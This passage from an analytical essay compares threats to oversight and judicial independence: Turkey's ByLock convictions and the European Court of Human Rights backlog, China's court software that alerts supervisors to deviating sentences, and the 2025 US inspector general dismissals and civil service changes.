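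The speed would have done less damage if the courts had been secure, but the judges who had to test the evidence had just seen the authorities dismiss and arrest their colleagues, sometimes on the same kind of evidence. The ByLock list also depended on a technical inference that few judges could check themselves, unlike Venezuela's Maisanta database, which recorded something people had knowingly signed.

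### Turkish courts since the judgment

The European court said the problem was systemic and ordered Turkey to fix it. Its press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), mentions about 8,500 similar applications waiting and around 100,000 identified users who might bring more. The Turkish justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, replied that the court had shown it could not rule impartially, according to *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling* in the pro-government Daily Sabah. In September 2024 the Kayseri court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again.

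The European Court of Human Rights has since dealt with the backlog in batches. In *Case of Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025), it saw no reason to depart from its earlier findings. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* (2026) says three group judgments of December 2025 exposed an automated system of collective punishment. The table also draws on the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws* and Samanyolu Haber's *AİHM'den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026). Both outlets are sympathetic to the Gülen movement.

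| Date of judgment | Applicants whose rights Turkey had violated |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 (*Yalçınkaya*) | 1 |
| 22 July 2025 (*Demirhan*) | 239 |
| 16 December 2025 | 2,420 |
| 5 May 2026 (*Yasak*) | 1 |
| 23 June 2026 | 893 |
| 29 September 2026 | 947 |

These total 4,501 people. *Yasak* extended the reasoning beyond ByLock, to a man whom Turkish courts had convicted over earlier, lawful work in the movement's educational network. The Stockholm Center for Freedom also reports justice ministry figures of more than 126,000 convictions since 2016 for links to the movement, with 11,085 people still in prison.

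The June judgments awarded no damages for distress and named a retrial as the best remedy in principle. Turkish law lets someone who wins in Strasbourg request a retrial, but it can end in another conviction, as Yalçınkaya's did. In September 2026 Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of parliament, called for a law allowing retrials for people convicted over ByLock and asked the Constitutional Court to reconsider its position, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

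Turkish courts have also resisted the European Court of Human Rights in other political cases. In August 2026 the European court ordered the release of Osman Kavala, a philanthropist in custody since 2017, and declared his conviction void. Its summary, *Türkiye must release Mr Kavala immediately* (2026), describes structural weaknesses that make it easier for the executive to influence judges. *Kavala says Turkish court's refusal to grant retrial damages judiciary's credibility* (2026) reports that by mid-October an Istanbul court had refused to reopen his case.

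Lower courts are now ignoring the Constitutional Court's judgments too. That month the court warned of "chaos" if they continued, after an Istanbul court declined to retry another defendant, Tayfun Kahraman, according to *Turkey's top court warns of 'chaos' over refusal to retry Gezi defendant* (2026). In 2019 the Constitutional Court had itself summarily rejected Yalçınkaya's complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

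## China's courts: software that compares judges' rulings with the norm

After the dismissals in Turkey, the remaining judges could guess which rulings might get them fired. Chinese judges get a more precise signal. Since about 2016, China's courts have built software that retrieves similar past cases, suggests sentences, and issues an alert when a draft ruling falls outside the usual range. In some courts the alert goes to the judge's superiors.

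This software is a tool of control, but it doesn't erode judicial independence, because Chinese courts were never independent of the Communist Party. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, also heads the Party group inside it. According to *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021), China led the world by 2021 in using automated analysis to monitor judges. Governments whose courts have more independence to lose could copy the method.

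### What the courts built

Chinese courts have had computers since the 1980s, but for decades they used them mainly for office work and publishing information. Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官*, dates the change to 2016, when national plans began to call for "smart courts". Judges now handle cases on an online platform, from filing to archiving. Each case has an electronic file, which can include recordings and automatic transcripts of hearings. The platform's tools draw on databases of past judgments and standards of evidence.

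By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had software that retrieved similar cases automatically, and about 91 percent of that year's new cases had an electronic file. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick 2026) cites an official report for 2023 that put the share of courts using sentencing tools at 91 percent. These figures come from the court system itself and do not show how often judges follow the software's suggestions.

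Li and Tian (2017), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, already described warnings for judges whose rulings deviated from those in similar cases. By 2018 many courts in Jiangsu province used a system that gave such warnings, which the provincial high court had developed with a law school, according to Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School*.

To issue an alert, the software needs an estimate of the normal sentence. A research project, *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, used 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges, and set out to predict the length of the sentence from the text of the judgment. Software can compare such a prediction with the judge's sentence and flag a large gap. The comparison cannot show whether the gap comes from a bribe, a mistake or an unusual case.

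### A theft case, step by step

Courts use different tools, so this example combines several of them. The sentences are invented.

1. Police send the file on a suspected thief to a prosecutor. Software such as Xiao Baogong suggests a sentence, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas*, and the prosecutor recommends one to the court.
2. The court opens an electronic file. The court's president and the head of the judge's division can look at it whenever they like, without the judge knowing.
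3. A tool such as the 206 System checks the evidence against a standard and proposes a range of sentences.
4. The judge searches for similar cases. The Supreme People's Court introduced this requirement in a trial rule, according to China Justice Observer, and the platform offers candidates.
5. The judge drafts a sentence of 20 months. Most people convicted of similar thefts got between 8 and 12, so the system issues an alert.
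6. The judge shortens the sentence or defends it. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, found that judges must justify a deviation to court leaders before they can go ahead.
7. The platform keeps a record of the judge's work, which can affect performance reviews, bonuses and promotion.

Courts differ in who sees the alert. Li and Tian describe one that reminds the judge to double-check. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts were trying a version that automatically warned the judge's superiors, mainly about criminal sentences. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, each court in the city of Yibin chooses which kinds of case to flag, and the warning goes to a higher court, where a person decides what to do.

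A judge who stays within the expected range may never notice the system. Fan calls this "silent" management because the system intervenes only when a judge breaks a standard or seems likely to. Court leaders still approve some rulings in advance and review others afterwards, and they can now also watch while the judge is working. Since 2023, a reform has given court presidents and division heads a stronger duty to review rulings. Fan (2025), in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, considers the reform an extension of the existing system.

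### Consistency, corruption and workload

The courts have a serious argument for the software: defendants who commit similar crimes should get similar sentences, whichever judge they draw. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that the identity of the judge explained between 5 and 11 percent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, so Wu proposed leaving them alone and concentrating on the few who strayed far from it, especially those who did so for several types of crime.

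Reformers also want to lighten workloads and protect courts from corruption and undue influence (Svetlicinii, 2022, *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*). Another motive is ideological. Papagianneas's dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, traces the reform to a Marxist-Leninist conviction that technology can turn the administration of justice into a real science, a view on which a judge's discretion looks like a source of error.

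The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI from replacing a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges remain responsible for the outcome and may use AI's results only for reference. The same passage, quoted in Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), also allows judges' supervisors to use the results for reference. A court can therefore use software to decide which judges to question without breaking the rule.

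### How judges respond

Luo's fieldwork gives the bleakest account, in which judges start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to support it. In one Jiangsu court, where the platform could draft a whole judgment from templates, judges called the result "multiple-choice justice". Luo does not say how many judges or courts the fieldwork covered, or how often an alert changed a ruling, so the evidence shows that judges feel the pressure but not how common it is.

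Fan reaches a similar conclusion by considering incentives. Judges are responsible for life for the quality of their cases, and their performance reviews depend heavily on things a computer can count. A judge who wants to avoid trouble will use less discretion, which also saves time. Fan bases this argument on what a rational judge would do and does not test it on data.

Some judges in Yibin resisted supervision by citing the principle that judges try cases independently, which Chinese law recognises in a limited form. The court responded by building its monitoring platform.

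There is better data on prosecutors. A study of data from Shanghai's prosecution service, summarised by the European Chinese Law Research Hub, found that cases handled with AI took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of the others. The AI-supported recommendations may have been better, but prosecutors may also have used the software in easier cases, or judges may have been reluctant to depart from a computed figure. The study also found that prosecutors had great difficulty departing from a suggested sentence once they had seen it.

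Stern and colleagues report that, as of 2021, the data were incomplete and many of the algorithms untested, which is a reason not to overrate the technology. Benjamin Liebman, a co-author of the study, told Wang in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts* that AI would be most useful in routine cases, where it was least needed because judges already decided them in much the same way. Chinese courts are also supposed to consider matters such as social unrest and the needs of weaker parties, and he found it hard to see how an algorithm could do so.

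### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

In June 2024, courts in the southern Chinese technology centre of Shenzhen introduced a system based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The city's intermediate court had assigned 11 judges full-time to help develop it. The system summarises the facts and the points in dispute, suggests questions for the hearing, and drafts the reasoning in judgments. In 2026 the courts added an agent that can plan a task and search the case file to answer a judge's question.

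Liu Zhuang, a law professor in Hong Kong, interviewed about twenty judges and developers in Shenzhen between July and November 2024. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that judges usually reach a preliminary decision, have the model write reasons for it, and then revise them. Unlike a sentencing alert, the model generates arguments for whatever the judge has decided. A judge who has to write out the reasons may notice that they don't hold up, so Liu and Li worried that using the model could reinforce judges' mistakes. Their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence on whether it does.

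Liu told Yicai that many Shenzhen judges were reluctant at first, but most used the system often once they found it saved time. Judges who handled small loans had little interest in it because those cases need hardly any reasoning. Some judges thought it was no good for the most complex cases, while others relied on it for complicated company disputes. The interviews covered one city and included people who had built the system, so they provide little evidence about courts with fewer cases or worse equipment.

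Liu expects judges to keep the final decision for at least ten years, partly because he thinks AI cannot yet assess evidence well enough. AI is improving too fast to safely assume this will stay true for ten years. His stronger reason is that the law holds the judge responsible, however capable the model is. But a judge can be legally responsible for a decision and still do little more than approve the AI's draft.

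The Supreme People's Court introduced its own model, Faxin, in November 2024. Its training data include almost 160 million judgments and material from an internal service that answers court staff's legal questions. Sprick quotes a promise in marketing material that Faxin "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". The court has also added Shenzhen's functions to the national case-handling platform, which 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying out by September 2026, according to Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

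Some press claims go further than this evidence. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court said AI had a role in every verdict. That may be true if the court counts any case that passed through a digital platform, but it doesn't show that AI influenced every outcome.

*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reported the city court's claim that each judge handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That implies 495 in 2024, but the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) had put the average at nearly 600 a year, probably because the two figures count different things. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so they don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

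Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, a judge on the Supreme People's Court, warned of bias, opacity and privacy leaks in September 2025. By November 2026 the court was consulting on new rules for AI-assisted trials. The court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) describes two meetings with legislators, academics, lawyers and central officials. One participant suggested asking more frontline judges. The participants agreed that judges must lead, that courts must not pursue efficiency alone, and that court presidents and division heads must keep their duty to supervise.

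### Local pressure and central supervision

Local officials and powerful companies can pressure Chinese judges, and a public record makes this harder. Liebman said a judge facing interference can now reply, "this is going online, I can't help you". A deviation alert could help in the same way. If a county official wants a light sentence for a friend, the judge can answer that the system would flag it.

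That judge looks independent to the county official but relies on the attention of a superior, who can also demand an explanation when the judge is right and the usual sentence is wrong. An alert triggered by a ruling's content does not separate misconduct from legal interpretation, as the Venice Commission does. It also gives the judge no protection if the superior is the one who wants a particular result.

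The software's effect on local pressure depends largely on who receives its alerts. A county official may be unable to interfere with an alert sent to a higher court, as in Yibin. But if the alert goes to the president of the judge's own court, an official with influence over that president could use the system to find and question a judge who refused to cooperate, which would increase local pressure.

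The software gives the centre a more reliable way to supervise judges. Fan reports that the court system now automatically collects judicial data from the whole country, so the Supreme People's Court can compare judges it could never have supervised in person. Luo adds that court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. By changing that definition, they could shift sentences in thousands of cases without giving any judge an order.

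Central authorities still cannot see everything the courts do. Stern and colleagues warned that relying on algorithms could create new blind spots. Liebman said there was good evidence that courts kept some sensitive cases off the public website, including ones involving influential companies. A norm calculated from published judgments would leave those cases out.

Meanwhile, the public can see fewer new judgments. Courts posted 19.2 million online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. In January 2024 they opened a national database that only court staff can search. The decline in publication has weakened judges' defence against local officials without reducing what supervisors can see. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) finds the same difference in official language about AI. In American, British and Australian courts, "transparency" helps the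 parties challenge a decision, while in China it makes the judge's work visible to supervisors.

Chinese courts imposed this software on themselves. Liebman had not seen an executive elsewhere use AI to restrict judges, but he could imagine one doing so, perhaps gradually. That executive would not need to lower the judges' retirement age or add seats to a court, and the judges would keep their posts and formal powers.

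## United States: inspectors general from 1978 to 2026

American law lets a president dismiss the inspectors general of the big departments for any reason, as long as he gives Congress that reason 30 days beforehand. President Trump ignored that condition in January 2025, when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later wrote that he had obviously broken the law, but she did not reinstate any of them. Since then the inspectors' offices have lost staff and published less, and a House committee has approved a bill to abolish the council that coordinates them.

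### The 1978 Act and its amendments

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, four years after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. Watergate had made Congress more willing to limit the executive, but Congress modeled the Act on the inspector general it had created in 1976 at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

The Act requires inspectors general to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. The agency head can then fix problems early, and Congress can learn about them even if the agency head would rather it didn't. But inspectors depend on the cooperation of agency officials, and they report those officials' failures to Congress, which sets the agency's budget. Lerner (2026) describes inspectors in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* as caught between the executive's priorities and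 their own independence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) explains that Congress chose a middle course between unlimited presidential removal and for-cause protection. According to the Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, lawmakers expected that requiring presidents to give Congress reasons for a removal would deter improper dismissals, but they still wanted presidents to remove inspectors who neglected their duties.

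Congress has amended the Act substantially four times:

| Year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More inspectors general, separate budget accounts for those in the big departments, and outside reviews of their audit work |
| 2008 | 30 days' notice to Congress before a removal, and a council to coordinate the inspectors |
| 2016 | Wider access to agency records |
| 2022 | "Detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal, and limits on who can fill a vacancy |

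The 2022 law also requires whoever takes over from a removed inspector general to tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working on, so a president should not be able to end an investigation quietly by removing the person in charge of it.

### Removals before 2025

Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general, confirmed and acting, soon after taking office in 1981. Members of both parties objected, and the dispute died down after he renominated five of the inspectors. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the responsible House committee, thought the lasting damage came from the impression that inspectors were political appointees who should expect to leave when the administration changed. Until 2025, each new president after Reagan let the sitting inspectors general keep their posts.

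Presidents still removed individual inspectors general. Barack Obama dismissed one in 2009 and Joe Biden one in 2024, and some members of Congress objected both times. Trump removed two in the spring of 2020, Michael Atkinson at the intelligence agencies and Steve Linick at the State Department. He gave the required notice but little reason beyond a loss of confidence in them. Atkinson had earlier decided that a whistleblower's complaint about foreign interference in an election was urgent enough to go to Congress.

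Trump also replaced two acting inspectors general that spring. His choice at the Transportation Department, Howard Elliott, also ran the department's pipeline safety agency, so he was in charge of auditing a department he helped manage.

Former inspectors general then asked Congress to write the acceptable grounds for removal into law, in *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms*, published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group. In 2022, Congress instead required fuller explanations for removals. It also required acting inspectors general to come from an inspector general's office, which ruled out appointments like Elliott's.

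### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 the White House personnel office sent inspectors general a two-sentence email saying that the president was removing them because of "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Mike Ware, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration and chair of the inspectors' council, was among those dismissed. He replied the same day that the dismissals were not legally sufficient.

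The White House called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*. The Washington Examiner's *The inspectors general have a circle of unaccountability* defended the dismissals as a first step towards restoring accountability. Neither justification explains why the president could not have sent Congress a letter and waited a month. The government's lawyers did address this, arguing that limits on removing these officials conflict with the president's constitutional powers. Florida and Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, each filed a brief supporting the government.

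Counts of the dismissals differ, mostly because they cover different periods and offices:

- Government Executive counts 17 on 24 January.
- The Congressional Research Service wrote "over a dozen" three days later, and included acting officials. Its later figure of 18 covers early 2025, so it probably adds a removal that followed.
- Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, put the total at nearly 20 by June 2026.
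- The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, counts 11 of 13, but only for Cabinet departments.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined. The known cases support this, though by a narrow margin, since Reagan alone removed 15. But Reagan removed them before the notice rule existed, and he rehired some of them.

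### The Reyes ruling

Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February 2025, including the inspectors general of the defence, state and health departments. They argued that Trump had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons the law requires. At a hearing in March, Judge Ana Reyes said she was uncomfortable with letting the president break the law without consequence. But she doubted that reinstatement would achieve much, because he could put the inspectors on leave and dismiss them again a month later. The 2022 law restricts that kind of leave but would not have prevented a second dismissal.

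In her ruling on 24 September, Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law and wrote that the inspectors "deserved better from their government". She still refused to order their reinstatement. Courts normally issue such an order only if money could not make up for the harm, and she found that losing 30 days in office did not meet that standard.

Reyes formally left the merits undecided, so no judgment yet declares the dismissals unlawful, though some headlines suggested a more final ruling. She also did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional. She paused the back-pay claim until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The two sides reported back on 13 July 2026, and a week later she told them to prepare to argue for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The case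 was still open, mainly over money, and she wanted to meet the two sides in the week of 24 August.

The inspectors' case could also backfire. The Congressional Research Service warned in January 2025 that the government might use such a lawsuit to challenge even the procedural rules on removal. If the government won, future presidents would not have to notify Congress of removals at all.

Reyes's reasoning is hard to fault as ordinary injunction law, but it leaves the notice rule with very little force. The rule was meant to give Congress a month to ask what the inspector had been investigating, object in public, and make sure that someone else took over the work, not to guarantee anyone a job. Congress lost that month, but the people in court were the inspectors, who had to show harm to themselves. The most they can now expect is money, perhaps not much, since the president could have removed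 them lawfully after 30 days. That may not deter a president who wants to stop an investigation quickly.

The delay also mattered, because by the time Reyes ruled, eight months after the dismissals, the Senate had confirmed a successor to one of the eight plaintiffs. In Poland, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice suspended the judges' retirement law before the government had filled their posts.

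### Vacancies and successors

When an inspector general leaves, the first assistant takes over automatically. A president who prefers someone else can choose any sufficiently experienced official from an inspector general's office, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. By September 2025 Trump had replaced three acting inspectors general, including René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of the department's job cuts.

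Trump also nominated permanent successors. Cheryl Mason, now inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins. He chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department. Public Citizen says most of the replacements have close ties to the administration, questionable independence or a history of unethical or potentially illegal conduct.

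The law requires presidents to choose inspectors general for their integrity and ability, without regard to party. Someone with a political background can still be a good auditor, and a person who has worked in a department knows where its problems are. The Senate confirmed Mason even though she may have to examine decisions on which she advised the secretary, which makes her position more awkward than D'Esposito's in that respect.

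Outsiders will find it difficult to show that an inspector general has gone easy on an agency, because the evidence would be an investigation that never happened. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. Public Citizen links several of Trump's removals to reports that criticised his administration, or to an inspector general's duty to pass whistleblowers' disclosures to Congress. That pattern does not easily explain the January dismissals, which affected many agencies at once.

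Some people inside the system are more positive. *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that one acting inspector general told a conference in July that it was "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the administration's focus on fraud. That may well be true for those who investigate fraud by contractors or benefit claimants, but it is weak evidence about conditions for those who want to investigate their department's leaders.

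### The inspectors' council and the bill to abolish it

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains the staff of inspectors general, organises reviews of one office by another, and runs their joint website. The inspectors general elect its chair from among themselves. A senior official from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, serves as its executive chairperson.

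The council also lets inspectors general complain together, which makes them harder to ignore or fire than if each complained alone. In 2015 Justice Department lawyers issued an opinion that reduced inspectors' access to their agencies' records. A former Homeland Security inspector general recalls in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs* that more than 60 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress, sponsored by the council. Congress strengthened their right of access the next year.

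The Office of Management and Budget withheld funding from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency in the autumn of 2025, which closed the council for more than a month. Lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's treatment of inspectors general would discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

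On 22 July 2026 the House Oversight Committee approved a bill to abolish the council one year after enactment. OMB would take over some of the council's work and write the standards for inspecting the offices of inspectors general, and the government's law enforcement training centres would train those offices' staff. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would end any council function it does not assign elsewhere. The full House had not scheduled a vote by 24 September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

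The bill's supporters are right that the council's Integrity Committee, which investigates inspectors general accused of misconduct, has done its job badly. *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the committee had received 16,245 complaints between fiscal year 2021 and the first half of 2025, which led to 460 cases for review and 15 investigation reports. Many of the complaints may have had no merit, but the committee did not consistently follow its own rules for screening them. Only 24 percent of cases met all the time limits, and the quickest investigation took 427 days against a legal limit of 150, according to The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*. In a July letter to the council, the House Oversight Committee (2026) added that some final reports did not reflect the conclusions of the office that investigated.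 Nearly all of this happened before Trump's dismissals, so the administration did not cause it.

James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, said the council had "ballooned into a bureaucratic mess" and that some inspectors general could not get help from it, according to the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Clay Higgins, who introduced the bill, accused the Integrity Committee of partisan bias. The council's chair picks the four inspectors general on the Integrity Committee, so inspectors general accused of misconduct face a panel of their peers, and it is reasonable to want someone else to judge them.

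But GAO addressed its eight recommendations to the council itself, which accepted them all. The recommendations call for fuller records and an explanation whenever the Integrity Committee disagrees with the investigators. The House committee voted for abolition about three weeks after telling the council to fix its procedures immediately, too soon to know whether the fixes would work.

The bill also goes well beyond the problem GAO found. Slow misconduct inquiries justify changing who handles them, but not letting the White House write the standards for inspecting its own agencies' auditors. Republicans who support the plan would have to accept a Democratic president's budget office having the same power. The council also sometimes has to criticise the White House, as Ware did in a letter in January 2025, and OMB seems very unlikely to do that.

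Fifteen former inspectors general, who had served under presidents of both parties, opposed the bill in a letter published by POGO (2026). Three of them are plaintiffs in the case before Reyes. They agreed that the system could be improved but wanted Congress to strengthen the council. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a panel of the council's former leaders recommended reforms in September.

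### What the offices now produce

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared the output of Cabinet departments' inspectors general in the six months from October 2025 to March 2026 with their average from 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports. By the end of May 2026 its staff was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024. The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

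| Inspector general's office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

The Partnership's explanation is that an office can usually choose which investigations to open, so it drops them first when it is short of staff. This fits the table, where reports in these three offices fell about twice as much as staff. But it does not explain why the Education Department's audit reports fell by 66 percent, even more than its investigative reports. Lower funding from Congress does not explain the loss of staff either, because Congress has on average refused to cut the offices' budgets since fiscal year 2024.

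The Partnership discusses the 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 as a reason why reports came out late, but the shutdown also took up nearly a quarter of the six months being measured. An office that closed completely would have lost about as large a share of its working time as the average fall in investigative reports, and a larger share than the average fall in audits. The true effect is probably smaller, because offices can do different amounts of work during a shutdown. The shutdown could still account for much of the average decline, but not for falls of more than half or for the loss of staff.

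The comparison has other weaknesses:

- The years from 2020 to 2024 included an enormous amount of pandemic spending, which may have given inspectors more fraud to investigate than usual.
- The average hides wide differences. Eleven departments issued fewer audit reports than before and two issued more. For investigations, eight of the 11 departments counted had a decline.
- The figures cover one half-year, and many of the reports in it must have come from work that began earlier. The effect of losing staff in 2026 may not be visible yet.

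Counting reports is also a crude measure of oversight, because a review of one clinic counts as much as a review of a whole department. The Partnership concedes this but sees little reason to think the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. The offices look much better when measured by the potential savings they identify, which the council's annual report for fiscal year 2025 put at nearly $66 billion, according to the National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026). But those savings depend on agencies acting on the recommendations, a few large audits can dominate the total, and some of the work probably predates the dismissals.

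Neither measure would show whether an office was avoiding subjects that might embarrass the department's leaders, which is what critics worry about most. Such an office could still publish plenty of reports and identify large savings. To detect the problem, someone would have to read the reports and compare their subjects with those of earlier years.

The inspectors' twice-yearly reports to Congress have also been slow to appear. Those for the half-year to September 2025 took 106 days to reach the public, twice the usual time. The shutdown probably explains much of that delay, and most offices returned to normal for the next period. The Homeland Security Department is an exception, as its report took nine months, about five months longer than the law allows, and its next one was still missing in mid-August. The office blamed the three shutdowns it had been through. Agency heads release these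 reports, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the inspector finished late or the agency held the report back.

### Proposals to protect inspectors

The most common proposal is to allow removal only for cause, sometimes with fixed terms. This would address the weakness Reyes identified, because a president without a valid ground for a dismissal could not simply repeat it 30 days later. A U.S. House bill, *H.R. 3735* (2025), would limit the reasons for removal and create an inspector general for the president's office. It went to the House committee that later voted to abolish the council.

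The courts may not allow Congress to protect inspectors general from removal without cause. *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021) examined how far the Constitution lets Congress go, and Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* explains that Supreme Court decisions have since made such protection even more doubtful. For-cause rules also make it harder to remove a bad inspector general. In Brookings' *Who is watching the watchdogs?*, a former inspector general recalls a few colleagues who lacked the skills or temperament for the job, and others who stopped making hard decisions. He wants a clearer removal process and better ways to deal with such colleagues.

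Just Security considers moving inspectors general to the legislative branch, where the president could not dismiss them. GAO already works this way. But inspectors learn much from working inside an agency, and employees know where to find them. Some also investigate crimes, which is normally an executive function, so part of each office would probably have to stay in the executive branch. Congress could also pressure inspectors it employed, especially if they were investigating a programme that its leaders liked.

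Federal News Network's *Focus on how a 'good' inspector general performs* (2026) proposes judging inspectors general by set performance factors. This could expose weak inspectors and make it harder for a president to invent a complaint against a good one. But if the factors reward the number of reports or the dollars saved, inspectors will have a reason to prefer easy cases to an investigation of the agency head that might take two years and save no money.

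A narrower repair would add a remedy to the notice rule. Congress could provide that a removal without notice has no effect until 30 days after the notice arrives, and that the inspector general keeps full access to the office until then. A president could still dismiss any inspector general, so this would be easier to defend in court than for-cause protection, though the government's argument against the existing rule would apply to it too. It would also restore the month of notice that Congress lost in 2025.

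That month helps only if Congress acts. The Senate can already refuse to confirm a nominee who has just worked for the agency's leaders, and both chambers can hold hearings when an acting inspector general reports obstruction. Neither step needs a new law or raises a constitutional question. But in 2025 and 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers, and Trump replaced Rocque even after she told Congress about the stonewalling at the Education Department.

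## United States: civil service protections and independent agencies

In June 2026 President Trump gained much more power to dismiss two kinds of official. On 3 June he signed an order that made about 8,000 senior career civil servants removable at will. On 29 June the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop him from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, and its reasoning probably covers dozens of similar bodies, including the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants.

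### From patronage to the merit system

For much of the nineteenth century, new presidents gave government jobs to party supporters, and postmasters and customs clerks expected to lose theirs when the other party won. In 1881 a man who had failed to get a post shot President James Garfield, who died that September. Congress responded with the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced competitive examinations for some posts and barred agencies from dismissing people in those posts for refusing to give money or work to a party. At first the Act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs. Presidents could add others, and several did so shortly before leaving office, which protected the people they had appointed.

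The Pendleton Act left agencies free to dismiss employees for most other reasons. Since 1912 the law has allowed dismissal only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", such as misconduct or poor work.

For decades a single commission both managed hiring for the president and heard appeals from employees who said the government had treated them unfairly. Congress separated these jobs in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978:

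- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs personnel policy for the president.
- The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals. It has three members, no more than two from the same party, and under the statute the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- The Office of Special Counsel investigates "prohibited personnel practices", including nepotism and retaliation against whistleblowers, and can take cases to the board. It has nothing to do with the special counsels who investigate presidents.

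Congress later also made it a prohibited practice to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking the law. US law therefore protects some officials who refuse illegal orders, as well as those who disclose wrongdoing.

### Schedule F and its successor

These protections never covered everyone. Agencies can dismiss people without cause if their jobs have a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". Presidents had long used this exception for political appointees, who normally leave when the president does. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a new category for career officials whose work fitted the same description. Joe Biden revoked it in 2021 before it had much effect. In 2024 his administration gave employees a right to appeal if an agency moved them into such a category against their will.

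Trump revived the plan on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. OPM estimated that it could cover 50,000 people. Its final rule of February 2026 cancelled the appeal right and put the president, not OPM, in charge of choosing the posts. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that giving the president this role matters in court because the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or badly explained, but current case law does not count the president as an agency.

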